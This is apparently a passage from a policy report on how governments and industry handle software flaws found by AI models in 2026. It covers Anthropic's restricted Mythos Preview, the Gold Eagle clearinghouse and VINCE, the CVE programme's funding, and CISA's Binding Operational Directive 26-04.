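Agreements to slow AI development are much more controversial than sharing information about flaws. After Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion.

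Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history justifies caution about a joint delay, but it gives companies little reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a competitor's product.

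### Powers that only states hold

Unlike companies, governments can order a vendor to act, prosecute attackers, and shield businesses from lawsuits over information they share. Their intelligence services may also know which flaws foreign attackers are preparing to use. That knowledge would greatly help a maintainer with fifty reports decide which to fix first, since attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws.

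In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced hacking models were "months away" from public availability, as CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports. A general warning like this may persuade a company's board to spend more on security, but it doesn't identify the flaws that engineers need to fix.

Critics doubt that governments pass on the more useful details. The Internet Governance Project points to the falling number of participants in the main US programme for automated threat sharing. An intelligence service may also prefer to keep a flaw secret for its own use.

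Companies hold a good deal of intelligence themselves. Meserole testified that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many firms, each of which can see suspicious accounts and patterns of use on its own systems. A public body would have to collect this information from them before sharing it.

These objections weaken the claim about intelligence more than the claim about legal powers. Even if an agency performs poorly, Anthropic still can't compel a vendor to fix a flaw or exempt its partners from antitrust law. Whether secret intelligence helps defenders depends on how much of it agencies release, and how soon.

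### Restraint that binds only one company

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview. Another developer could sell a comparable model to anyone, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once the weights were public, people could run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate a lag of about eight months, based on general past trends. By most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or is slightly less than a year away from them, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

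If the institute's range held for Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. One company's restraint can give maintainers a few months, but repairs have been taking longer than that.

One objection is that US law doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory either. Rostoum expects AI-assisted bug finding to spread like earlier offensive technologies, which a few states or companies controlled at first but many people eventually obtained. If it does, stricter US rules could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers.

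A domestic rule could still stop a cautious US company from losing business to a less cautious one. It could also slow copying by foreign laboratories. If several US companies have comparable models, a foreign laboratory needs access to only one for distillation, so holding back the others achieves little.

These measures only give defenders more time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare them to China's Covid-19 policy, which kept infections low for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been willing to take the vaccine. They think restricting models makes sense only if defenders use the extra time to fix software and install the tools they will need.

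### The case for letting industry lead

The Internet Governance Project has said that Glasswing's club-like governance needs to change, and it doesn't propose to leave everything to Anthropic. It would build on coordinated disclosure, which needs no official permission, and have developers give strong models to many defenders at once. Each defender knows its own systems and can test a patch without breaking something that depends on them.

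In that system, a central office that had to approve access would add delays. It might also come under the influence of the companies it dealt with most, a problem known as regulatory capture. Large developers could then help write requirements that their smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Tews (2026) argues that government is too slow. Glasswing's partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared that their findings would guide attackers. By May, Anthropic had decided that keeping the findings confidential was riskier than sharing them, and it changed the confidentiality rules. Tews thinks that a federal agency would still have been working through its comment period then.

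The example shows that a company can react quickly. But Anthropic was correcting its own rule, and the organisations that had gone without the findings had no say in either version. Tews also wants government to set minimum standards, fill gaps that industry leaves, and keep the leading companies from becoming the only ones allowed to compete.

A 30-day government review can matter a good deal when the lead is short, since it would take up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. However, a foreign laboratory can't distil a model until it can query it, so delaying the release may also delay the copy. How much harm the delay does depends on whether defenders can use the model during the review.

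Voluntary action has also drawn wide support. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) describes an open letter of 27 August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. More than 200 companies had signed within days. The signatories endorsed three measures of progress: how much of their systems their defences cover, how fast they contain attacks, and whether their fixes work.

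Because the letter contains no binding targets, Rob Smith's *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) advises business customers to demand the figures from their suppliers. A large bank can do that, but a small water utility has much less bargaining power.

The history of coordinated disclosure only partly supports the case against a public role. According to Aspen Digital's paper, the search for flaws at first followed no consistent rules, and coordinated disclosure emerged in the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre. The US Department of Energy's response team later helped found an international forum for such teams, and NIST wrote guidance. Public bodies therefore helped build the decentralised system, but they did not decide who could look for flaws.

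### Three proposals in between

Several proposals are intended to make private programmes fairer or more useful without slowing them down. They differ most on whom to help first.

| Proposal | Who comes first | What government does | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Digital | Organisations whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, and those best placed to find flaws | Helps to bring companies together under public rules | Who enforces the rules |
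| Ee and Kraprayoon | Essential services, and software that many sectors share | Pays for tools, buys them and helps to install them | Where enough money and engineers would come from |
| BSA | The most capable defenders | Agrees a voluntary release process with industry | What happens if a developer refuses |

Under Aspen Digital's proposal, "Responsible Advanced Access", a developer would have to state who is eligible for early access, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates them and who sets the rules. The paper treats licences as unnecessary. It suggests using existing forums, such as the councils where each infrastructure sector already meets government, and accepts that public money may be needed. All four writers work for Comcast, a large US cable and internet company that might well qualify for early access. The requirements are still sensible,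 and an excluded company could use the developer's statements to contest a decision.

Ee and Kraprayoon ask much more of government. They want something like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would first decide which defenders need help most. National laboratories could then test AI tools on digital copies of industrial control systems, and teams of engineers would help hospitals and utilities install the tools.

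A small version of this already exists. A US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is making a digital copy of a whole hospital for testing.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants governments to support phased release. Its paper *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* recommends a voluntary process that is structured, transparent and consistent across countries. The process would apply only to models substantially better at finding and exploiting flaws than those already available. Predictable rules would help address the complaint that nobody knows how Anthropic chooses who gets early access.

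Giving models to the most capable defenders first makes sense for widely used software, since one fix at Microsoft can protect millions of customers. It also favours companies like those BSA represents, while a hospital with two IT staff would get access late. Ee and Kraprayoon would reach some such organisations through the cloud and security firms that already serve them, which seems a sensible compromise. This still leaves out equipment that those firms don't manage, and volunteers who need time more than tools.

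### Which premises evidence can settle

The premise about neglected defenders rests largely on evidence, which is better for open-source projects than for hospitals. Anthropic's dashboard counts reported vulnerabilities that are still unpatched, but nobody has comparable figures for how many hospitals or water utilities have installed the fixes. The premise that other developers will catch up also rests on evidence. Estimates of the lag vary, but all are under a year.

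The antitrust concern depends on both law and fact. Data on whether Glasswing's members won customers from excluded rivals would help assess it, but Singh offers none. Governments have unique legal powers, but how well they use them and how much useful intelligence they share can only be judged agency by agency.

The accountability argument differs from the others because good results would not settle it. Mosk found that Glasswing's partners disclosed far more flaws without taking longer to fix them. Someone could accept those findings and still object that a private company had decided who got access first. Someone else might think a company may offer its product to whomever it likes, even if hospitals get it last. Evidence about gaps in coverage can show the harm from that choice, but it can't establish who has the right to make it.

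## Gold Eagle: the United States government's clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. A clearinghouse is a central body that receives reports, checks them, removes duplicates, ranks them and passes them to those who can act. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, about three months after Project Glasswing. Companies join voluntarily, and the order behind it provided no new funding. The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse and CISA carries out much of the work, but neither appears to have published how many reports have come in or how many fixes have followed.

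### What the order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d), printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with three jobs:

- Coordinate scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software.
- Find flaws and confirm that they are real.
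- Decide which fixes matter most, and help get patches to the people who need them.

The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, as well as CISA and the National Security Agency, which has its own uses for unpatched flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part through "voluntary collaboration". Section 2(d) doesn't require companies to join or to fix flaws the clearinghouse reports to them.

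The order makes all of this subject to available funds, and the White House (2026) described the clearinghouse as using the government's existing powers and resources. The order also tells the budget office to look for grant money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. This is an odd priority because detection is the step that has already become cheap. The order has no similar clause to pay maintainers for time spent on repairs.

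The public launch came 12 days after the deadline. Officials said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports but named no participating companies. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists other details missing from the announcement, including how the programme chooses which software to test, how long findings stay secret, and whether a vendor that learns of a flaw through the programme may warn its own customers.

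At least one participant is publicly known. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, told its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it was involved and would pass on relevant information. Members could also apply by email to join directly. A small utility is much more likely to hear of a flaw through WaterISAC than through a programme for large software companies.

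### From report to patch

Much of the system relies on VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, an older website where finders, vendors and coordinators work on a flaw in private. CERT/CC, a coordination team at Carnegie Mellon University's federally funded Software Engineering Institute, developed VINCE in 2020. CISA has used it for its own cases since that year.

Accounts of how Gold Eagle fits in differ slightly. Paul Ruggiero of the institute told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in AI-found reports in bulk, use automation to analyse and rank them, and deliver them to CERT/CC. CISA's August release puts Gold Eagle in front of VINCE instead. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle does the first screening, and the reports that qualify open cases in VINCE. On either account,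 a report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Intake: a company that has run a model over a software library submits its findings. Officials said that the clearinghouse would also search for flaws with closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos.
2. Automated checks: software tests whether each finding holds up and compares it with earlier reports. The agencies have not explained how the test works.
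3. Ranking: engineers from industry and government decide what to deal with first, as a senior official explained in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
4. Coordination: a person opens a case and brings in the vendors or maintainers affected.
5. Delivery: once there is a fix, or advice on how to manage without one, the clearinghouse passes it to agencies and companies. In July officials were still building a way to do this without leaks.

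The fourth step is slow and relies on personal contact. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a report is first held as pending while coordinators question the finder. After they accept the case, each vendor has to list its products as affected, unaffected or unknown, and may add a statement for publication. The coordinators typically share a draft of the public notice and its expected date with everyone involved before publishing it.

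According to slides in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), CISA's analysts also search CVE records and old cases to check that a flaw is new, and a laboratory assesses its impact if necessary. Gold Eagle's main promise to maintainers is that much of this checking will happen before a report reaches them.

This process was designed for exceptional cases. In older guidance, CERT/CC said it would consider stepping in if, for example, a vendor had been silent for about two weeks, a flaw affected many vendors, or the damage could be nationwide. It promised users a response within three days. Anthropic's models alone identified nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws between September and November.

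### The move to VINCE-NT

On 17 September CISA switched to a new platform, VINCE-NT ("new technology"). The university had hosted the old platform, VINCE, with CISA's sponsorship. CISA's own disclosure team now owns and manages the new one, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). VINCE-NT has better tools for sorting reports and partly automates the publishing of advisories. Open cases were to move over in the following weeks, while closed ones stay on VINCE.

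It is unclear whether CERT/CC still coordinates reports of AI-found vulnerabilities, as the institute expected in August, or CISA's staff have taken over. That matters because the two teams have different budgets and different relationships with researchers.

VINCE-NT also gives CISA better statistics on its cases, so the agency should be able to count what it receives and measure how long each step takes. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic for its backlog because Anthropic publishes the numbers, but Gold Eagle doesn't publish comparable ones.

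Katie Moussouris heads the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities. In the firm's *Gold Eagle*, she recommends measuring how many flaws get fixed, how quickly, and how often they come back, before and after a new programme begins. Without those figures, nobody will be able to tell whether the programme helped.

### How much removing duplicates can help

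A hypothetical queue illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a team of maintainers receives 60 reports a week and fixes 20, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 40 a week, so a report that arrives in week t has 40t others ahead of it and waits 40t / 20 = 2t weeks. A report from week 3 waits six weeks. A 90-day embargo lasts just under 13 weeks, so reports that arrive after about week 6.5 are still unfixed when their embargoes end.

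If half of the reports are duplicates and a clearinghouse removes them, the team receives 30 a week. The backlog then grows by only 10 a week, the wait falls to t/2 weeks, and reports don't start missing the limit until about week 26.

Half is a generous assumption, since about 23 percent of the entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates in November. The table compares the effect of removing that share with the effect of doubling the team.

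| | Reports a week | Fixes a week | Wait in week t | Reports start to miss 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearinghouse | 60 | 20 | 2t weeks | about week 6.5 |
| 23 percent removed as duplicates | 46 | 20 | 1.3t weeks | about week 10 |
| Half removed as duplicates | 30 | 20 | 0.5t weeks | about week 26 |
| Twice as many people fixing | 60 | 40 | 0.5t weeks | about week 26 |

The share of duplicates could be higher than in Anthropic's ledger, because many companies now run similar models over the same popular libraries. But the queue grows in every row of the table. Removing duplicates slows that growth, and the queue will clear only if the team fixes reports faster than new ones arrive. If half the reports were removed and the staff doubled, 30 reports would arrive each week and the team could fix 40.

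The example counts every report as the same amount of work. In practice, a maintainer may spot a duplicate in minutes but need a week for a difficult flaw, so removing duplicates may save less work than the table shows. False reports can take longer, because someone has to prove that the flaw doesn't exist. The example also ends with the patch, which the hospital still has to install.

Ranking could matter more than removing duplicates. If 15 of the 60 weekly reports are dangerous and the team always handles those first, the dangerous flaws hardly wait. The team then has room for only five of the other 45, so the backlog still grows by 40 a week. That would be a good outcome if the ranking is right, but ranking correctly is hard when attackers exploit so few of the recorded flaws.

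A clearinghouse can also delay reports. If its analysts take six weeks of a 90-day disclosure period to pass on a report, the maintainer has less than seven weeks left to fix the vulnerability.

### Who should lead it, and who will do the work

Critics quoted by Cybersecurity Dive objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Moussouris argued that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and maintainers have built with CERT/CC over decades and, to some extent, with CISA. The Treasury lacks those relationships, and coordination is not part of its mission. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, US law authorizes the homeland security secretary, whose department includes CISA, to set policies for coordinating disclosure.

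Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, similarly said that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and that the administration then cut its staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He would rebuild the agency. He also said that the private sector was doing a great job and that government had no need to step in. Together, his remarks are a better argument against creating a new body than against any government role.

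There are some reasons for the Treasury to lead Gold Eagle. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the department already works with them. It is also one of seven federal bodies with duties under the 2015 information-sharing act, and its inspector general audits that work every two years (Treasury OIG, 2026). But sharing warnings about attacks is different from persuading volunteers to fix software such as an image library.

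The dispute matters less now that CISA manages the platform, but the Treasury could still influence whose software gets priority. A department responsible for the financial system might reasonably put banking software ahead of hospital scanners, and without published criteria a hospital couldn't tell whether that had happened.

The shortage of analysts is a more serious problem because it would remain whoever was in charge. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Moving the work to CISA may not solve this. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He has seen fewer alerts from CISA over the past year and blames lower staffing and budgets, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The executive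 order directed the government's personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but recruiting and training analysts takes time.

The official answer to the shortage is automation, which will help with the volume, but someone still has to catch the automated checks' mistakes. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about validating reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have learned to separate the real flaws that models like Mythos find from the nonsense. That may be true of careful organisations, but CISA itself passed on the alert about a SQLite flaw that an AI had made up in July, the month Gold Eagle launched.

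### Partial coverage and competing hubs

Gold Eagle can coordinate only its participants' scanning. Moussouris pointed out that other researchers will keep searching whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic benefit would be to stop government agencies from repeating each other's scans.

In the queue example, the clearinghouse's benefit depends on how many reports pass through it. If it receives only 20 of the 60 weekly reports and removes half of those as duplicates, the maintainers still receive 50 a week. They start missing the 90-day limit at about week 8.5 instead of week 6.5.

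Low coverage matters less for flaws that affect many products at once. Lorenc doubted that anyone would go to Gold Eagle first, but expected people to use it for flaws that need national coordination. Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, is a precedent. In 2021, after attackers exploited it, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the software that contained it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

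Three industry hubs appeared at about the same time. Each does part of what the order asks of Gold Eagle:

- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates the disclosure of flaws.
- Athena, from Chainguard, organises findings.
- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, sells fixes.

Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into existing ones. CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them.

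More hubs could mean more duplicate reports, because a hub that removes every repeat from its own list can still send a maintainer a flaw that the other three have already reported. To prevent this, the hubs would have to compare lists, which means sharing details of unpatched flaws with organisations that may be commercial rivals. Until the hubs agree on a reporting order, finders have to guess whom to tell first. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes that the hubs will work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

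The critics were most positive about what the government could do once a fix exists. Officials could use intelligence about attackers to rank flaws, help operators apply the patches, and tell them how to limit the danger when they can't patch an industrial machine. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks this would help local governments and other small operators most, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

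A flaw in a remote-access tool may be urgent for a bank that uses it every day and irrelevant to a hospital that has switched it off. Moussouris argues that no central body can give both the same patching order and be right each time. A useful warning would therefore explain who is at risk and why, so that each organization can decide for itself.

### A single store of unpatched flaws

Collecting reports of thousands of unpatched flaws in one place gives hackers a reason to attack it. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot." Hackers who broke in would no longer have to search a thousand projects one by one. VINCE held secret reports long before Gold Eagle, but the large number of flaws found by AI makes the collection far more valuable.

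The platform and its operator both have reported security weaknesses. vuln.today's *Vince*, a page on a site that collects CVE records, lists seven vulnerabilities in the VINCE software. One from 2026 let an outsider forge an email's sender to create or change tickets. An earlier one exposed information about users to other logged-in users. Both were medium severity, and neither shows that anyone stole a report. According to Luta Security, CISA also left access keys for its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months.

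Some of the risk comes from how coordination works. In VINCE, a vendor who joins a case late can read the whole earlier discussion. That saves time when a flaw affects 50 companies, but an intruder who gets into any one company's account can also read the case.

Storing less would help, but a clearinghouse needs the details of a flaw to recognise duplicate reports. It can't rely on hashes, as Anthropic's public ledger mostly does before disclosure, because two people who find the same flaw will describe it differently and produce different hashes. It could delete the details once a fix is out, although slower repairs would leave it with more to protect. It could also keep the details of the most dangerous flaws separate from the rest.

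### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a central sharing system before. Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA programme that grew out of the 2015 information-sharing act, lets computers exchange indicators of an attack, such as an internet address that hackers have used. The Internet Governance Project cites the programme's record as a reason not to build another clearinghouse.

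By 2024, the number of participants had fallen 65 percent from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal participants and 87 others, which implies a peak of about 300. The volume of indicators rose that year, but one private platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

Federal agencies were reluctant to share incident details automatically, partly because they lacked staff and partly because of their own rules. Many recipients ignored the information they received because it lacked the context they needed to act on it safely. For example, a list of suspicious addresses isn't much use to a hospital if nobody explains which ones matter or what might stop working if it blocks them.

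A flaw report, unlike an indicator, usually has a particular maintainer or vendor who can act on it. Gold Eagle's checking and ranking are also meant to supply the missing context. The comparison is therefore weaker than the Internet Governance Project suggests, but it still shows that rising volume can hide a failing programme. If CISA eventually publishes only the number of reports received, readers will learn little from it. The number of participants, the share of reports from the largest one and the number of fixes would be much more informative.

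### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports a flaw to the government may worry that a customer will sue or that a regulator will ask why the flaw was there. The 2015 information-sharing act is meant to reduce that worry. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the act protects companies from liability when they share threat indicators or defensive measures and when they monitor networks for attacks. It also provides an antitrust exemption, protects the confidentiality of shared information, and limits how regulators can use that information in enforcement.

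The act counts information that identifies a security vulnerability as a threat indicator, so an ordinary flaw report probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the act covers all of Gold Eagle's other work, such as agreeing who scans which software. Wiley advises unsure companies to consult a lawyer and look for other protection, for example in the terms on which they join. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that the lack of detail about protections could make companies hesitate, especially when a flaw has no fix yet.

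The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time through funding bills. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced another spending bill that would extend the act's protections to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

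A long renewal has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill lasting until 2035, and *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign by 35 industry groups. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked the renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

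At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. The evidence for this claim is thin. Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the act was fully in force, so legal protection alone doesn't make companies share. Daniel told Roll Call that existing members of sharing groups had not changed much during the year of short extensions, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

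Gold Eagle needs new participants, however, and it asks them for information more sensitive than a hacker's internet address. Daniel would renew the act unchanged for a few years while Congress updates its definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks. Paul loses the committee chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. His likely successor, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored one of the bills to extend the act through 2035.

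## Public vulnerability catalogues and federal patching deadlines

Most serious flaws, whoever finds them, end up in public catalogues that the US government pays for. Security teams around the world use these catalogues to decide what to patch. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and it uses its own catalogue to decide which flaws qualify.

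### What each catalogue adds

The CVE record for the invented flaw in the image-reading library appears on 19 May, with a number, a short description, the affected versions and a link to the maintainer's notice. Analysts at NIST can then add a severity score and product names that software can read. CISA adds its own assessment of how useful the flaw would be to an attacker. If attackers start using the flaw, CISA also adds it to its much shorter catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

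| Source | What it adds | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | A standard number and a basic description | MITRE, a non-profit, under a contract that CISA pays for |
| National Vulnerability Database | A severity score, the type of mistake, and machine-readable product names | NIST |
| Vulnrichment | Whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it gives | CISA |
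| Known exploited vulnerabilities | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw | CISA |

MITRE shares the work of writing records with hundreds of software vendors and other organisations that have authority to assign numbers to flaws. A volunteer board guides the programme. Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to run CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities section, explains in a post for the security firm runZero that CISA pays for the programme year by year.

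Private security tools depend on these records. A scanner typically lists the software on a hospital's network and compares the names and versions with the catalogue. If a record has no machine-readable product name, the scanner may miss the match, and someone has to read the description. The hospital can also use the shared number to see that a vendor's notice, a scanner's alert and a government warning are about the same flaw.

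The catalogue is incomplete even when the process works as intended. According to CISA's guidance for agencies, some flaws never get a CVE number, including many in individual web services.

### The contract that nearly ran out

In April 2025 the CVE programme came within about a day of losing its funding. MITRE warned the board that its contract would run out on 16 April, and CISA extended the contract by 11 months. Companies and intelligence agencies relied on the programme, but no other funder was under contract to take over.

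At 2025's pace, a one-week gap in numbering could have left about 900 new flaws without a public identifier. Vendors could still have published their own notices, but scanners and customers would have had to match the notices that described the same flaw.

That August, two CISA officials promised to keep supporting the programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025). In September 2026 Chris Butera, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, said the agency had sustained it for "more than 25 years without fail". The programme kept running, but its users had learned that one late contract could stop it. The officials' promise doesn't remove that risk, because their successors or Congress can change the budget.

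### More entries and less analysis

According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), the programme had published just over 67,000 new records that year by mid-September 2026. Two months later, CVE.ICU's count was nearly 98,000. If the two counts are comparable, the pace roughly doubled, from about 260 records a day to about 500. At that pace, a one-week gap would affect more than 3,500 flaws.

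NIST was already struggling as submissions to its vulnerability database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities dates from 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In 2026, NIST began prioritizing flaws in that catalogue and flaws in critical software. Other flaws still get a CVE number but may wait longer for a score and product names.

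This is a reasonable way to use a small team, but a flaw enters CISA's list only after someone has used it in an attack. An organisation that wants to patch before the first attack needs good information about flaws that are not on the list yet.

On 23 September CISA published a white paper about moving the CVE programme from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". It covers governance, participation by the software community, data infrastructure and the content of the records. The experts who spoke to Starks liked the aims and doubted the plan:

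- Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in the new era when he saw better data and better decisions based on it.
- Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that nothing in the paper would fix the biggest problem. A large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier, so scanners can't match them.
- Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the paper's suggested signs of success but doesn't publish the results.

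Alrich's objection is the most serious because, as records arrive faster, people have less time to read the ones that software can't match. Condon's objection would be the easiest to answer.

In August NIST asked the public how to modernise its database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for two non-profits, the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They argued that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed structural changes to the whole CVE system. The wider scope makes sense, because NIST's analysts spend less time on CVE records that arrive complete.

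CISA's capacity is also in doubt. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and its budget cuts have led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over the CVE programme. Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief, was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Some of the best-informed outside commentators, including Beardsley and Lauren Zabierek, used to work at the agency.

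### The attempt to write CISA's role into law

The contract scare led to a proposal in Congress, as described by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Their Amendment 812 would make four main changes:

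- Control: CISA would formally run the CVE programme instead of only sponsoring it.
- Money: funds that Congress provides for the programme would stay available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of a budget year. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad.
- Board: a board of at most 15 would replace the present 21 members and three liaisons. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty.
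- Planning: CISA and NIST would write a joint ten-year plan to modernise the CVE programme and NIST's database.

Beardsley liked much of the text, although he might lose his seat because of the change. The board has little power today, and he would like it to be able to make MITRE improve the quality of records. However, he noted that the text barely addresses the large number of flaws found by AI, which can't wait for a ten-year plan. CISA officials also warned against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

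The funding clause would have let CISA keep unspent funds from one year to the next, making a sudden gap less likely. It would have helped less than it seems to, because Congress would still have had to provide the funds.

The amendment had not become law by 8 December 2026. On 30 June the House rejected the procedural rule for debating the defence bill, so members never voted on Amendment 812. The Senate's draft didn't mention CVE, and Democrats blocked that bill for a time in a dispute over Iran, as The Record reported. On 8 December the House published a new text of the whole bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which still had to pass both chambers.

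### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

CISA issued its patching order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June 2026, eight days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CISA said the directive reflected the executive order's priorities, but the directive's legal force comes from an older law on federal information security. It replaces two earlier directives, including one from 2021 that gave agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, whether or not the affected machine was publicly accessible.

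CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts flaws by whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE number. Each agency has to answer the first itself, because only it knows where its machines are.

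Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations. These five come from Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a company that sells scanning software:

| On exploited list | Reachable from outside | Can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
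| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

Summaries of the directive differ on whether the three-day deadline covers exploited flaws that give an attacker total control of an internal machine but can't be exploited automatically. Tenable's summary includes them, while SecurityWeek's includes flaws on internal machines only if an attacker can automate the exploit.

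An agency's deadline for patching a flaw shortens if CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and lengthens if the agency takes the affected machine off the internet. Disconnecting the machine is a quick way to reduce the danger when a patch needs testing.

The check for intruders is new. Attackers have already exploited every flaw on the list, and installing a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's guidance sets a demanding schedule, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Within two hours of a listing, a federal agency should know whether the flaw calls for the check. Within a day, it should save evidence that a restart would erase and install critical patches. A report on what happened is due by the end of the third day.

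### Whether agencies can keep up

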